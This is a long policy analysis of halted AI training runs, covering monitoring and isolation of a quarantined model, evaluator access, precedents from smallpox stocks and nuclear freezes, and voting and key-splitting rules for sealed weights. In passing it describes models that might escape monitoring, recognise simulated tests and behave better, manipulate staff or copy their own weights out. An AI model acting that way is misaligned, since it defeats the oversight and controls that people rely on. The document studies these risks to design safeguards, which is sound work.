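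Monitoring also helps, but it is slower than isolation. OpenAI uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A model connected to the internet could do a lot of damage in that hour, but an isolated one probably couldn't escape.

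These precautions answer the objection fairly well for interpretability research and for questioning a model that has no tools, but less well for long tests of agents. Testers can simulate only part of the internet, and a capable model may recognise the simulation and behave better than it otherwise would. Making the test more realistic also makes a failure more dangerous. Some questions may therefore have to wait, such as how the model behaves with real access to other companies' systems.

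Refusing to test the model at all also has a drawback, because the people deciding whether to resume training, keep the weights sealed or delete them would have to rely on whatever the developer learned before the halt.

### What outside evaluators need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors need to do more than prompt a model and read its answers. It recommends also giving them access to the weights and activations, so that they can make stronger attacks, interpret the model and fine-tune it. It also recommends sharing the training methods, the data and the results of internal tests, which would help auditors decide what to look for. To limit leaks, the paper suggests safeguards such as letting auditors work at the developer's site, where they can study the weights without taking a copy.

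For a halted model, this would mean access for all six kinds of research in the table. Evaluators would also need the intermediate checkpoints and the versions without safeguards, which are the most dangerous files to open. The sealed site could provide all of this without any files leaving the building.

METR, which had to investigate the Hugging Face incident from transcripts, likewise wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved. Companies have begun to accept part of this. Amodei proposed in September that AI companies host embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and he wants a federal law to include them. Anthropic has started working with some. According to his November essay, the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* recommends similar steps across the industry.

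Evaluators would have fewer rights under MIRI's treaty. The inspectorate's own officials would carry out its tests, and member governments might receive only a summary of the results. The treaty would also authorize mandatory tests only for models that a developer trains, or trains further, within its limits. A frontier model that the treaty had halted would apparently be exempt unless someone trained it again.

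Giving evaluators employee-like access would not solve the problem either if the developer had locked out its employees, as OpenAI did with the quarantined model. Evaluators would need a right to run the halted model that does not depend on staff access.

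## What happened to smallpox virus, nuclear material and risky virus research in earlier halts?

Governments have stopped dangerous work before and had to decide what to do with the material left behind. One American and one Russian laboratory still hold live smallpox virus, 33 years after the first deadline for destroying it. North Korea, by its own account, began extracting plutonium from stored reactor fuel within a month of breaking the inspectors' seals. Iran could reinstall stored centrifuges much sooner than it could replace a disabled reactor core. When the United States stopped paying for certain virus experiments in 2014, it let laboratories keep the viruses they already had. Model weights are easier to copy than any of this material, so only some of the lessons apply to them.

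### Two laboratories with smallpox

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus, called variola, has no animal host, so from then on it survived only in laboratories. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2022) reports that 75 laboratories stored it in 1975 and only two did by 1984. Those two were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow, whose collection went in 1994 to Vector, a state laboratory in Siberia.

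Researchers at the two sites need WHO's permission for each project that uses live virus. *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021) describes the procedure. An expert committee or a smaller technical group debates the proposal, and WHO either refuses it or grants permission for a particular purpose and a fixed period. The researchers report their results every year and can request an extension if they haven't finished. Under the rules in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to make live virus from its DNA, and other laboratories may hold no more than 20% of its genome.

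A fair amount of research has continued under these rules. According to WHO (2022), in late 2021 CDC held 360 distinct samples and Vector held 120 strains. CDC reported using live virus 28 times, 25 of them to develop antibody treatments. When one of CDC's storage freezers failed that April, staff moved the samples to another, returned them in August and informed WHO in writing.

WHO is supposed to inspect each site every two years. WHO (2026) found nothing at CDC this spring that needed immediate correction. But WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to Vector between February 2019 and October 2023. The COVID-19 pandemic caused at least the first part of the delay. An inspection system for sealed models would need a plan for when inspectors can't travel.

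### Forty years of postponement

In 1986 a WHO committee saw no need to keep the live virus. One of its members had consulted about 60 virologists in 21 countries, and only five wanted to keep the virus indefinitely. According to Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, the committee decided in 1990 that the two laboratories must destroy their stocks by December 1993, and it wanted scientists to sequence the genome first. Russian scientists finished the first sequence in 1992, but virologists were still arguing about whether to destroy the stocks, and in 1994 the committee postponed their destruction.

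The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, then chose a new date, 30 June 1999. When that date came, it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). In 2002 it extended this "temporary" retention without setting an end date. In 2011 Iran led opposition to a plan, backed by the United States and Russia, to set a date for destruction in 2016. MyJoyOnline reported that the Assembly put off the decision for three years instead.

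The Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus in 2024 and plans its next review for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. Moss and Smith noted in 2021 that the Assembly had delayed destroying the stocks but had never revoked its 1996 recommendation to do so.

Lane (2011), in *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, argued for destroying the American and Russian stocks of smallpox virus. He thought that researchers had largely completed the approved work, and that hostile states or terrorists might cite the stocks to justify making their own biological weapons. He added that if the two countries destroyed their stocks, everyone would know that any new case of smallpox was deliberate.

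Damon, Damaso and McFadden (2014), in *Are We There Yet?*, wanted to keep the virus because regulators had not yet fully licensed the new drugs and vaccines, and because researchers might need it to check future diagnostic tests. They conceded that most experts in WHO's recent reviews were leaning towards ending research on live virus. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov call destruction pointless because some country may have kept samples and scientists could build the virus from its published genome. Researchers have already made horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. But destroying the two collections would end the risk of an accident or theft at those sites, so "pointless" is too strong.

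The research has continued partly because it has been useful. In 2018 most of WHO's committee still wanted live virus for developing antiviral drugs, and thought it important to license a second drug that worked differently from the first. American regulators approved one in 2021. The committee said the research programme was meeting its objectives, but two years later it concluded that live virus was still essential. WHO's *根除天花* (2024), a report to its executive board, gives several reasons. Doctors might avoid the second drug because of its side effects, some patients had developed resistance to the first, and fewer people now had any immunity. Mpox, a related disease, had also caused more than 92,000 confirmed cases in 116 countries, and some governments had fought it with products developed for smallpox.

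These are decent reasons, but a condition such as "until the essential research is done" may never be met, because good research raises new questions. The people who judge whether it has been met may also have an interest in the answer. Damon worked at CDC and both Shchelkunovs at Vector, and each laboratory has a permanent representative on WHO's committee. The committee should hear them because they know the virus better than almost anyone, but it is less obvious that they should help decide.

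### The vials in the storage room

On 1 July 2014, American officials learned of vials labelled "variola" in a government laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland. The vials were in an unused part of a storage room (MLO, *CDC issues media statement on newly discovered smallpox specimens*, 2014), in a cardboard box inside an unsecured refrigerator (Scientific American, *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH*). The room held 12 boxes containing 327 vials of various pathogens (Duke Science & Society, *More than smallpox found in NIH storage room*).

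According to WHO's 2019 report, staff moved 16 suspect vials to CDC, where tests found live smallpox virus in six, including a previously unknown strain. CDC sequenced the samples, then destroyed them in front of WHO staff and other witnesses.

Officially, CDC had held the only American stock for 30 years. The United States had no apparent motive for hiding a few old vials in a refrigerator, so this was almost certainly an honest mistake. One likely cause is the laboratory's transfer from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to the Food and Drug Administration in 1972. The find also weakens Lane's last argument, because a new case could come from a forgotten box even if the official stocks were gone.

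A custodian may also deceive other countries. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to the United States in 1992. Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* says he told the CIA that the Soviet Union had stockpiled several tons of smallpox virus as a weapon, in breach of a treaty it had joined, and that Vector had taken part. Two years later, Russia moved its official collection to Vector. WHO's inspections there check whether staff handle the declared virus safely and would be unlikely to reveal a stockpile elsewhere.

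### North Korea's sealed fuel

North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its nuclear site at Yongbyon. In return, a consortium led by the United States promised fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons (PBS, 2002). The most dangerous material at the site was about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained plutonium. American specialists helped to seal the rods in canisters in a cooling pond, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored them with seals and cameras. There was no significant research programme, and North Korea even refused to let the inspectors measure how much plutonium the rods contained.

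Under the agreement, the rods would leave the country only once construction of the new reactors was well advanced. The consortium had not reached that stage when the deal collapsed in 2002, so the fuel was still in the pond.

On 12 December that year, North Korea told the inspectors that it would restart the site. On 21 December, according to the IAEA (2002), it cut most of the seals at the reactor. It then removed the seals from the fuel pond, which the IAEA (2002) called a matter of "great non proliferation concern". By 24 December it had also cut most of the seals at the plants for making new fuel and for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out.

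*Getting Back to Go* (Wolfsthal, 2003), published on 31 January, discussed reports that American satellites had seen trucks moving fuel rods. The trucks might have been taking used rods from the pond to the plutonium plant, or new ones to the reactor. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited in January 2004 and saw that the pond was empty. North Korean officials told him that they had processed all 8,000 rods between mid-January and the end of June 2003. If so, they started less than four weeks after removing the seals from the pond and finished about six months after removing them.

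Keeping the rods saved North Korea a lot of time. The Mail & Guardian reported during the crisis that North Korea would have to wait at least a year to remove new fuel from the restarted reactor. Hecker estimated that the old rods held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium and that the reactor could produce about 6 kilograms a year, so making the same amount from new fuel would have taken four or five years.

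The freeze kept this plutonium out of weapons for eight years, and the seals helped the IAEA tell the world about each step within days. But the seals couldn't physically stop a government from using fuel on its own territory. Other governments had a few weeks to respond and did not prevent the reprocessing.

### Iran's centrifuges and the Arak reactor

In 2015 Iran made a deal with six countries to limit its nuclear programme. It had two possible routes to a bomb: enriching uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges, or making plutonium in a heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak. Under the deal, Iran put its surplus centrifuges into storage and disabled the reactor's core.

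According to the Swedish research institute SIPRI, Iran agreed to cut its basic centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to 6,100. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* reports that Iran removed 4,112 of them from one hall at its Natanz plant, at about 147 a day, and stored them in another hall there. The IAEA watched the removal and monitored the storage. A little research continued, since Iran could still test single machines of four advanced types with uranium, according to Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*.

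At Arak, Iran removed the calandria, the large vessel at the centre of the reactor, and filled its openings with concrete. The IAEA (2016) verified that nobody could use the vessel in a reactor again. In an interview translated by MEMRI, an Iranian spokesman said the other side had at first wanted Iran to cut the core into pieces. Iran kept it whole as a symbol of its nuclear industry.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. That September it dropped the limits on centrifuge research. Within weeks, inspectors reported that Iran was reinstalling advanced centrifuges it had removed under the deal. Iran had also removed roughly 14,000 surplus basic centrifuges. Reinstalling them all at the same rate would take about three months, but it would probably take longer because technicians have to connect and test them.

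The reactor had still never run when Israel bombed it in June 2025, more than nine years after Iran disabled the core. The comparison with stored centrifuges is a little unfair, because the reactor was unfinished when Iran disabled it and Iran was rebuilding it to a new design that would produce less plutonium. Even so, replacing a reactor vessel filled with concrete is harder than reconnecting a working centrifuge from storage.

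Iran may have prepared for that. Mosaic's *An Iranian Official Flaunts Violations of the Nuclear Deal* (2019) reports that Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said on television that the country had bought new equipment for Arak. He also denied that Iran had filled the core with cement, which contradicts the IAEA's inspection, so his account is doubtful. But if Iran had spare parts for the core, disabling the old core delayed Iran less than the other governments believed.

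### The pause on risky virus experiments

In 2012 two research groups caused alarm by making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. This led to a moratorium of about a year on such work, according to Akst in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. "Gain-of-function" research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, often to learn which mutations to watch for in nature.

The US government imposed a longer pause on 17 October 2014, after several safety incidents in its own laboratories. It stopped new funding for work that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. SARS and MERS are dangerous lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. Studies of the viruses as they occur in nature could continue. Instrument Business Outlook reports that the government also encouraged researchers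 with existing funding, or funding from other sources, to stop voluntarily.

Researchers therefore had to predict the result of an experiment to know whether the pause covered it. NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and asked the scientists in charge to assess their own work, according to the health department (HHS). Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two bird flu groups, told KCUR (2014) that he would pause experiments the government had already approved. He was still waiting to hear whether some of his other projects had to stop.

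*The New York Times* later reported a total of 21 halted projects, of which NIH exempted ten over the next three years, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS scientists wanted to adapt the virus to mice so that they could test vaccines and drugs in the animals. With nearly half of the projects exempted, it seems more likely that the original rule was too broad than that the exemptions were too generous, since the mouse experiments made a virus more dangerous to mice in order to protect people.

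The pause applied to funding for experiments, so laboratories did not have to destroy or hand over the strains they had already made. They presumably kept them in their own freezers under the usual safety rules, though there is no public list of what happened to each one. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government adopted a new review process for such research. By early 2019 the government had cleared both bird flu groups to resume. The laboratories had kept what they needed to start again, as a developer would during a halt in training.

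### How model weights differ

| | Making a copy | Storing or moving it | Replacing it after destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | Requires living cells and a suitable laboratory | A small vial | A skilled laboratory could build it from the published genome |
| Used reactor fuel | Impossible | Heavy, radioactive canisters | Years of running a reactor |
| Model weights | Takes one command and costs almost nothing | A few drives | Anyone with enough chips and the training recipe could make a similar model |

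Nuclear fuel is the weakest comparison. Inspectors can count fuel rods and notice when one is stolen, but they can't detect a copied file by checking what is missing. The fuel also had to pass through a large plant before it could be used in a weapon, so North Korea needed months, and satellites could photograph the trucks. A finished model can run as soon as someone loads it onto chips, so the weeks of warning that other governments had in the winter of 2002 might shrink to hours.

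Smallpox is a closer comparison to model weights, because a tiny sample is enough to grow more and a vial is as easy to hide as a drive. But growing the virus takes equipment and training and can kill the person doing it, while copying weights is routine work for any engineer. A frontier developer therefore probably has at least as many forgotten copies of its weights as the American government had forgotten vials of smallpox. The lesson about inventories applies even more strongly to weights, especially when a model moves from one custodian to another.

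In one way, weights are easier to control than nuclear fuel or viruses, because they can be encrypted. A metal seal only shows that someone has opened a container. If several countries each hold part of the key to an encrypted file, the country storing the file cannot read it alone, even after expelling the inspectors. North Korea would have needed help from abroad to use its fuel if a similar lock had protected it. A hidden, unencrypted copy of the weights would defeat this safeguard.

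The smallpox debate also shows that delaying destruction can make it less useful. In 1986, destroying the two official stocks would have put the virus out of reach of almost everyone. It would achieve much less now that scientists can build such viruses from published sequences. Deleting model weights loses most of its value within a year or two, so if a group keeps postponing the decision, deletion may no longer give it any extra time.

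WHO's system for reviewing smallpox research is the most encouraging of these precedents. For more than 25 years, an international committee has examined proposals for work on the virus, and the two custodians have kept submitting them. A similar system for AI would have to work on a larger scale. CDC used live virus 28 times in a year, while one study, of reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3, required 144 fine-tuned copies of the model. A committee could approve a programme of AI experiments but could hardly debate each experiment.

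The American pause on virus research is a close precedent for halting an AI model, because its main difficulty was predicting which experiments would increase a dangerous ability. Officials had to guess this in advance, and then spent three years making exceptions. People who halt a model will have to make the same guess about fine-tuning, and they would save their researchers a lot of time by settling the exemptions before the halt begins.

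The Arak reactor core is the least applicable precedent for model weights. Filling it with concrete was useful because a replacement is large and specialised, and few suppliers can make one. Weights can be replaced from any surviving copy, which works as well as the original. The nearest equivalent in AI is the data centre, which is also large and slow to replace.

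## What rules should a joint laboratory adopt for its halted models?

When a halt begins, the members of a joint laboratory may disagree about why it was necessary and how long it should last, so they need a default that applies until they vote for something else. For most halts, the best default is probably a short freeze for investigation and then sealed retention, with deletion available by vote. But voting rules alone can't protect a sealed model, because a member that holds part of the key can destroy it without asking anyone.

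### Three defaults

The members could freeze the models and allow open research on them, keep them sealed and allow only research that the members have approved, or delete them after a deadline. The deadline would give researchers a fixed time, say 90 days, to learn what they can before then.

The restart times below are for the earlier example of a very large run that is 90% complete, with the same 100,000 chips and no improvement in training methods.

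| | Freeze, open research | Seal, approved research | Deletion after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart time | 15 days | 15 days, plus the time to win a vote and decrypt the files | 15 days before the deadline, 146 days after it |
| Exposure to theft | High for the whole halt | Low, except while researchers have the model open | High until the deadline, then limited to undeclared copies |
| Research value | Highest | Good for planned studies, poor for urgent ones | High for 90 days, then limited to logs |
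| Reversibility | Members can still seal or delete | Members can still resume or delete, if enough of the key survives | None, though retraining could produce a similar model |

A freeze helps research the most but carries the greatest security risk. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) warned that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security. A theft can't be undone, so a freeze keeps the members' options open only as long as nobody steals the model.

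A deadline forces researchers to do the most important work first, but it also lets anyone who wants a private copy know how long they have to make one. After it passes, researchers can't apply newly invented methods to the models, the way OpenAI and Apollo Research applied a new test for reward-seeking to stored checkpoints of o3.

Sealing the model avoids most of these problems but slows investigators at the start, when they learn fastest. The members could therefore freeze the model for 30 days at an isolated site and seal it on day 31 unless they vote to extend the freeze. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, emergency changes to the training limits likewise lapse after 30 days unless the governments in charge approve them.

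### Who can stop a run and who can restart it

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed rules for stopping. An employee who suspects imminent danger tells a designated colleague, who halts the run. That colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer halts need approval from more senior people, and the board makes the final decision.

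Moving forward is harder, because the board must approve each major step by a supermajority, including the start of pre-training, the start of post-training and the first use of the model by staff. Before each vote, the engineers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. Resuming a halted run also requires a safety case and a supermajority. A simple majority is enough for less risky decisions that the board can reverse, such as approving a new evaluation method.

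These rules leave unclear what happens if the board has too few votes to resume but also can't agree to extend the halt. Hastings-Woodhouse's reasoning suggests that the halt should continue, and a joint laboratory should state this in its treaty.

Hastings-Woodhouse had a US government project in mind. In a joint laboratory, a government could tell one of its citizens on the staff to stop a run for political reasons. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this kind of sabotage and mentions a weaker rule, under which staff could only request a halt. It seems better to let staff halt a run but require senior approval to keep it halted for more than an hour, since an unnecessary one-hour halt does little harm when the run can continue from a checkpoint.

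Hastings-Woodhouse discusses model weights only as something that thieves or the model itself might copy out of the project. The report has no rule on whether to keep, seal or delete them during a halt, but its principle can be extended to these decisions. Sealing is reversible, so it should be easy to approve. Deletion is irreversible, so it should require a supermajority. Unsealing should also require one, because it exposes the weights to theft, which can't be undone.

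### What proposals for joint laboratories say about the weights

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized powers that would not depend on the United States or China. It recommends a few core facilities, fewer than one per member state, and quick decisions without long searches for consensus. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. The blueprint sets no rules for halts, storing the weights or members that leave. The choice about publishing would still affect every later halt, because the members could not seal or delete a model they had already published.

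Forethought's plan is for the project to encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give a part to each of the nine founding members. Decryption would require the agreement of two thirds of them, or six. Like the plan's kill switches, this would guard against the United States seizing the project. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a footnoted copy of the proposal, suggests Shamir's method of splitting a key, described earlier.

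Forethought's draft treaty has no separate rule for halted models, and its voting system would make one hard to add. Votes would be based on equity, of which the United States would have 52% and the other eight founders would share 15%. Releasing a model's weights or deploying a model would take two thirds of the votes, but the draft sets no such threshold for resuming a halted run or deleting a model. The United States could therefore apparently do either alone, unless the project's safety policy prevented it. It would still need five other founders to decrypt a sealed model.

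If votes were weighted by equity and a halt took a third of them, the eight smaller founders could not stop a run even if they all agreed. A laboratory that wants stopping to be easy should therefore give each member one vote on a halt.

### Nine members and seven key shares

Suppose a laboratory has nine members with one vote each. It takes three votes to start a halt, seven to unseal a model and eight to delete one. To enforce the rule on unsealing, the members split the key into nine shares, one each, so that any seven members can open the files together.

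If n is the number of shares and k the number needed, the model becomes unreadable for good once its holders have destroyed

n − k + 1 shares

Reading the sealed model takes seven of the nine members' shares, so any three members can make it unreadable by destroying theirs, which leaves only six. Deletion officially requires eight votes, but these three can achieve it on their own. Three votes are also enough to start a halt, so the same three members could stop a run, wait for the automatic seal and then destroy their shares without persuading anyone else.

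Three members could also keep the model closed by refusing to supply their shares. But a refusal, unlike the destruction of a share, could be reversed by a new government.

Shares can also disappear by accident. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, describes how an association of professional cryptographers split the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three parts to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to hold the election again. It switched to a system in which two of the three parts are enough. A commenter pointed out that two trustees could now conspire, which the original design was meant to prevent, and suggested requiring three parts out of five.

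Requiring seven of the nine shares protects against accidental loss much better than requiring all nine. If each member independently has a 5% chance of losing its share during the halt, the chance of losing the model is 37% when all nine shares are needed and 0.8% when seven are enough. If each member's chance is 10%, perhaps because the halt lasts for decades, the chance of losing the model when seven are enough rises to 5%.

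### What the remedies cost

Backup shares are the cheapest remedy for accidents. If each member keeps two copies of its share in different places, and each copy has an independent 5% chance of loss, the chance of losing the model falls to roughly one in a million. But this gives spies twice as many places to look. Backups also don't prevent deliberate destruction, since a member can destroy both copies.

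To prevent that, the members could give spare shares to a neutral custodian, such as an international organisation or a country outside the laboratory. The custodian would supply them only if seven members had voted to unseal the model and too few of their shares survived. The danger is that the custodian might break this rule:

| Spare shares with the custodian | Members who could make the model unreadable | Members who could open it with the custodian's help |
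|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 |

The two numbers in each row add up to ten, so each extra member needed to destroy the model means one fewer needed to open it improperly. The custodian would need five spare shares to make destroying the model as hard as winning the official vote to delete it. But the custodian and any two members could then open the model, which few governments would accept. Two spare shares seem a reasonable compromise for an ordinary model, because no minority could then destroy or open it. For a model that would be very dangerous in the wrong hands, the members might prefer no spare shares and accept that three of them could destroy it.

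Yearly tests of the shares would also help. Each member could use its share to help decrypt a harmless file encrypted under the same key, using methods that never assemble the key in one place. If one or two shares had disappeared, the remaining holders could issue a new set before a third went missing. The key would stay the same, and the new shares wouldn't work in combination with the old ones. But a member could still destroy its share the day after passing the test.

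An expiry date would address permanent obstruction. For instance, the custodian could hold one spare share and release it after five years, letting six members unseal the model. But some governments might have agreed to the seal only because three members could keep it closed indefinitely. Members that wanted to use the model would also have less reason to negotiate, since they could wait for the date.

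A different kind of expiry date would delete the model unless the members renewed the seal. If renewal took seven votes, three members could delete the model by voting against renewal. To keep the requirement of eight votes for deletion, the rules would have to let any two members renew the seal.

### Approving research on a sealed model

With a seven-share key, even a short test needs the cooperation of seven governments. Requiring that cooperation before every experiment would stop most research. A more practical rule would be for seven members to open the model for a set period, perhaps six weeks twice a year, and for a smaller number to approve projects within that period.

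Before any halt, the members could agree on a list of tests that only run the model at an isolated site. These would go ahead unless three members objected within two weeks. Fine-tuning a copy, which the researchers would later destroy, could require five votes. Connecting the model to an outside network or taking weights out of the building should require seven, because a mistake could be irreversible.

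Most governments lack the expertise to judge such proposals. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board itself to consist of technical experts who understand catastrophic risks, and the team that estimates risks to be separate from the people who manage them. In the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee that dealt with the use of the atomic bomb, but were not full members, and their advice was not binding. In a joint laboratory, a separate team could estimate the risk of each project before the board votes. The scientists who want to do the research should explain it to the board but not vote on it.

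The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has some rules for inspectors of ordinary training runs that would also be useful at the research site. Inspectors examine a developer's data under supervision and with their access logged, and they may not take away storage devices or data. Under the same rules, researchers could publish their findings but could not leave with the model's weights or recordings of its internal activity.

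Researchers might eventually be able to work in their own countries. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, and the start-up Mithril Security built a demonstration of a model running on secure hardware. In the scenario, a custodian lends a valuable model to a borrower it doesn't trust. The borrower runs the model on its own machines but can't read the weights directly, and the custodian gets reliable reports of how much computing the borrower has used. Until commercial chips are more secure, a shared site is safer. Usage reports would still be valuable there, because the members could use them to detect whether someone had run the model for longer than they approved.

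Any three members could still prevent all research by withholding their shares. A treaty could oblige them to cooperate with approved projects, but nobody could force a government to reveal its share. This drawback of sealing is a good reason to do the most urgent work during the initial 30-day freeze.

### When one country hosts the model

A country that stores the encrypted files could destroy them no matter how the members split the key, so at least two countries should each keep a complete set. An extra encrypted set adds little risk as long as the key stays safe.

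The host country has its best opportunity to steal the model when researchers open it, because the unencrypted weights are then on machines in its territory, where police or soldiers could seize them. Under Forethought's plan, half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. If researchers opened the model there, the US government would be in the best position both to seize it and to use it. The members could instead store and study halted models in a country with few AI chips. That country would find it harder to use a stolen model on a large scale, although a few chips could run one copy.

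The kill switches in Forethought's plan may not work from abroad. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that good security requires a data centre to have no outside connection, which means it can't receive a remote command. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, even the president would have to send a shutdown order through the designated person at the project. Each member of a joint laboratory could likewise station an officer at the site who has the authority to cut the power.

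The footnotes to Forethought's proposal mention a version that the United States might find more acceptable. Each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy them if it thought that others were breaking the agreement. This is a more proportionate threat than destroying a key share. If one of nine equal owners destroyed its chips, the laboratory would lose a ninth of its computing power and could buy replacements, whereas the loss of a third key share would leave the members with no model.

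### When a member leaves

A departing member can't open a sealed model with its one share, but its departure makes the model easier to lose. With one share gone, the other eight members still need seven shares, so any two of them can block access. If three members leave and take their shares, nobody can ever open the model.

When a member announces that it is leaving, the others should issue new shares among themselves. Requiring six of the eight new shares for access would keep the number needed to block it at three. The departing member should lose its access to the research site on the same day, even if it must give a year's notice before leaving, as in MIRI's draft treaty.

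The greater danger is that the member copied the model before the seal, perhaps through its own engineers or a data centre on its territory. Scher and colleagues propose short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. The country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But every member of the treaty's governing council would have to consent to an inspection, so the United States or China could prevent one on its own territory. A joint laboratory should not give the suspected member a vote. Even then, 24 hours is plenty of time to hide a portable drive, so inspections would be better at finding a data centre that was running the model.

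Penalties could discourage a member from leaving with a copy. Under Forethought's plan, a country that trained large models without permission would lose its share of the profits and its trade in AI products. That would hurt a small country badly but do much less to deter the United States, which would host half of the project's computing power.

Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join their agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. A member of a joint laboratory could similarly help train a model and then leave with a copy. The best protection is to keep complete weights only at joint sites from the first day of training, so that no member has its own copy to take. Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause, and one would be hardest to negotiate once a member wanted to leave.

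### Reviews with dates

Under the nine-member rules, a model stays sealed unless seven members vote to open it or eight vote to delete it. A split of six to three could keep it sealed for decades. Some halts could last that long, since Barnett and Scher plan for a long moratorium as well as a short pause. Governments have postponed destroying the smallpox stocks for more than 30 years, and the members could easily keep postponing a decision on a sealed model in the same way.

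The treaty should set dates for reviewing each halted model, perhaps after six months and then every year. At each review, the members would test their key shares, check that the files had not changed, and list the research that had used the model. They would then vote on whether to open, keep or delete the model, and publish their reasons. If nobody had proposed a study for two years, the research case for keeping it would be weak.

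A review also needs a consequence if the members fail to hold it. The laboratory could suspend all new large training runs until the review takes place, which would give members that want to build the next model a reason to review the previous one. Automatic deletion would be too drastic, because a few governments could delete the model by staying away from the meeting.

The number of votes needed for deletion could also fall over time, for example from eight to seven after two years and to six after four. Members that favoured deletion might then block other solutions while they waited for the threshold to fall. But the rule would prevent two governments from keeping a model forever when the other seven had long wanted to destroy it.

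### Should deletion take more votes than a halt?

The main argument for a higher threshold for deletion is that the members can correct a mistaken halt but not a mistaken deletion. In the earlier example, deleting a nearly finished model would waste about $630 million of chip time. If three votes were enough for deletion, a government with doubts about a run might hesitate to support even a short halt, for fear that others would use the halt to delete the model. A member whose staff had caused an accident might also vote for deletion to destroy the evidence.

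A high threshold for deletion also protects against cheating. A member with a secret copy gains the most from deletion, because it would then have the only copy. It has a strong incentive to argue for deletion on safety grounds, and the others could not easily tell whether it was sincere. If deletion takes eight votes, that member has to persuade seven other governments to give up the model.

The argument against requiring eight votes for deletion is that the safer option should need fewer votes, which is also the reason for making halts easy. For a model that could help a small group kill many people, deletion may be safer than storage, but an eight-vote rule would let two members keep the model against the wishes of the other seven. If thieves had a 1% chance of stealing a usable copy each year, the chance would be about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. Deletion also gains less time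 the longer the members argue.

For most models, the case for keeping them sealed is stronger than the case for deleting them, because sealing already removes much of the danger and the members can still delete the model later. The case for deletion is stronger when a finished model is dangerous to run, since researchers can learn a good deal from weaker models and a single theft could be catastrophic.

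The laboratory could therefore require eight votes to delete an ordinary model and five to delete one above a defined level of danger. The members would have to define that level before training began. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting danger thresholds for halts in advance, along with tests of whether a model could do large-scale damage, such as by guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. The same tests could determine how many votes deletion takes. Independent experts should run them during the 30-day freeze, while the model is still open. Deletion should require eight votes only if the results show that the model falls below the danger level, so five would be enough if the tests were inconclusive.
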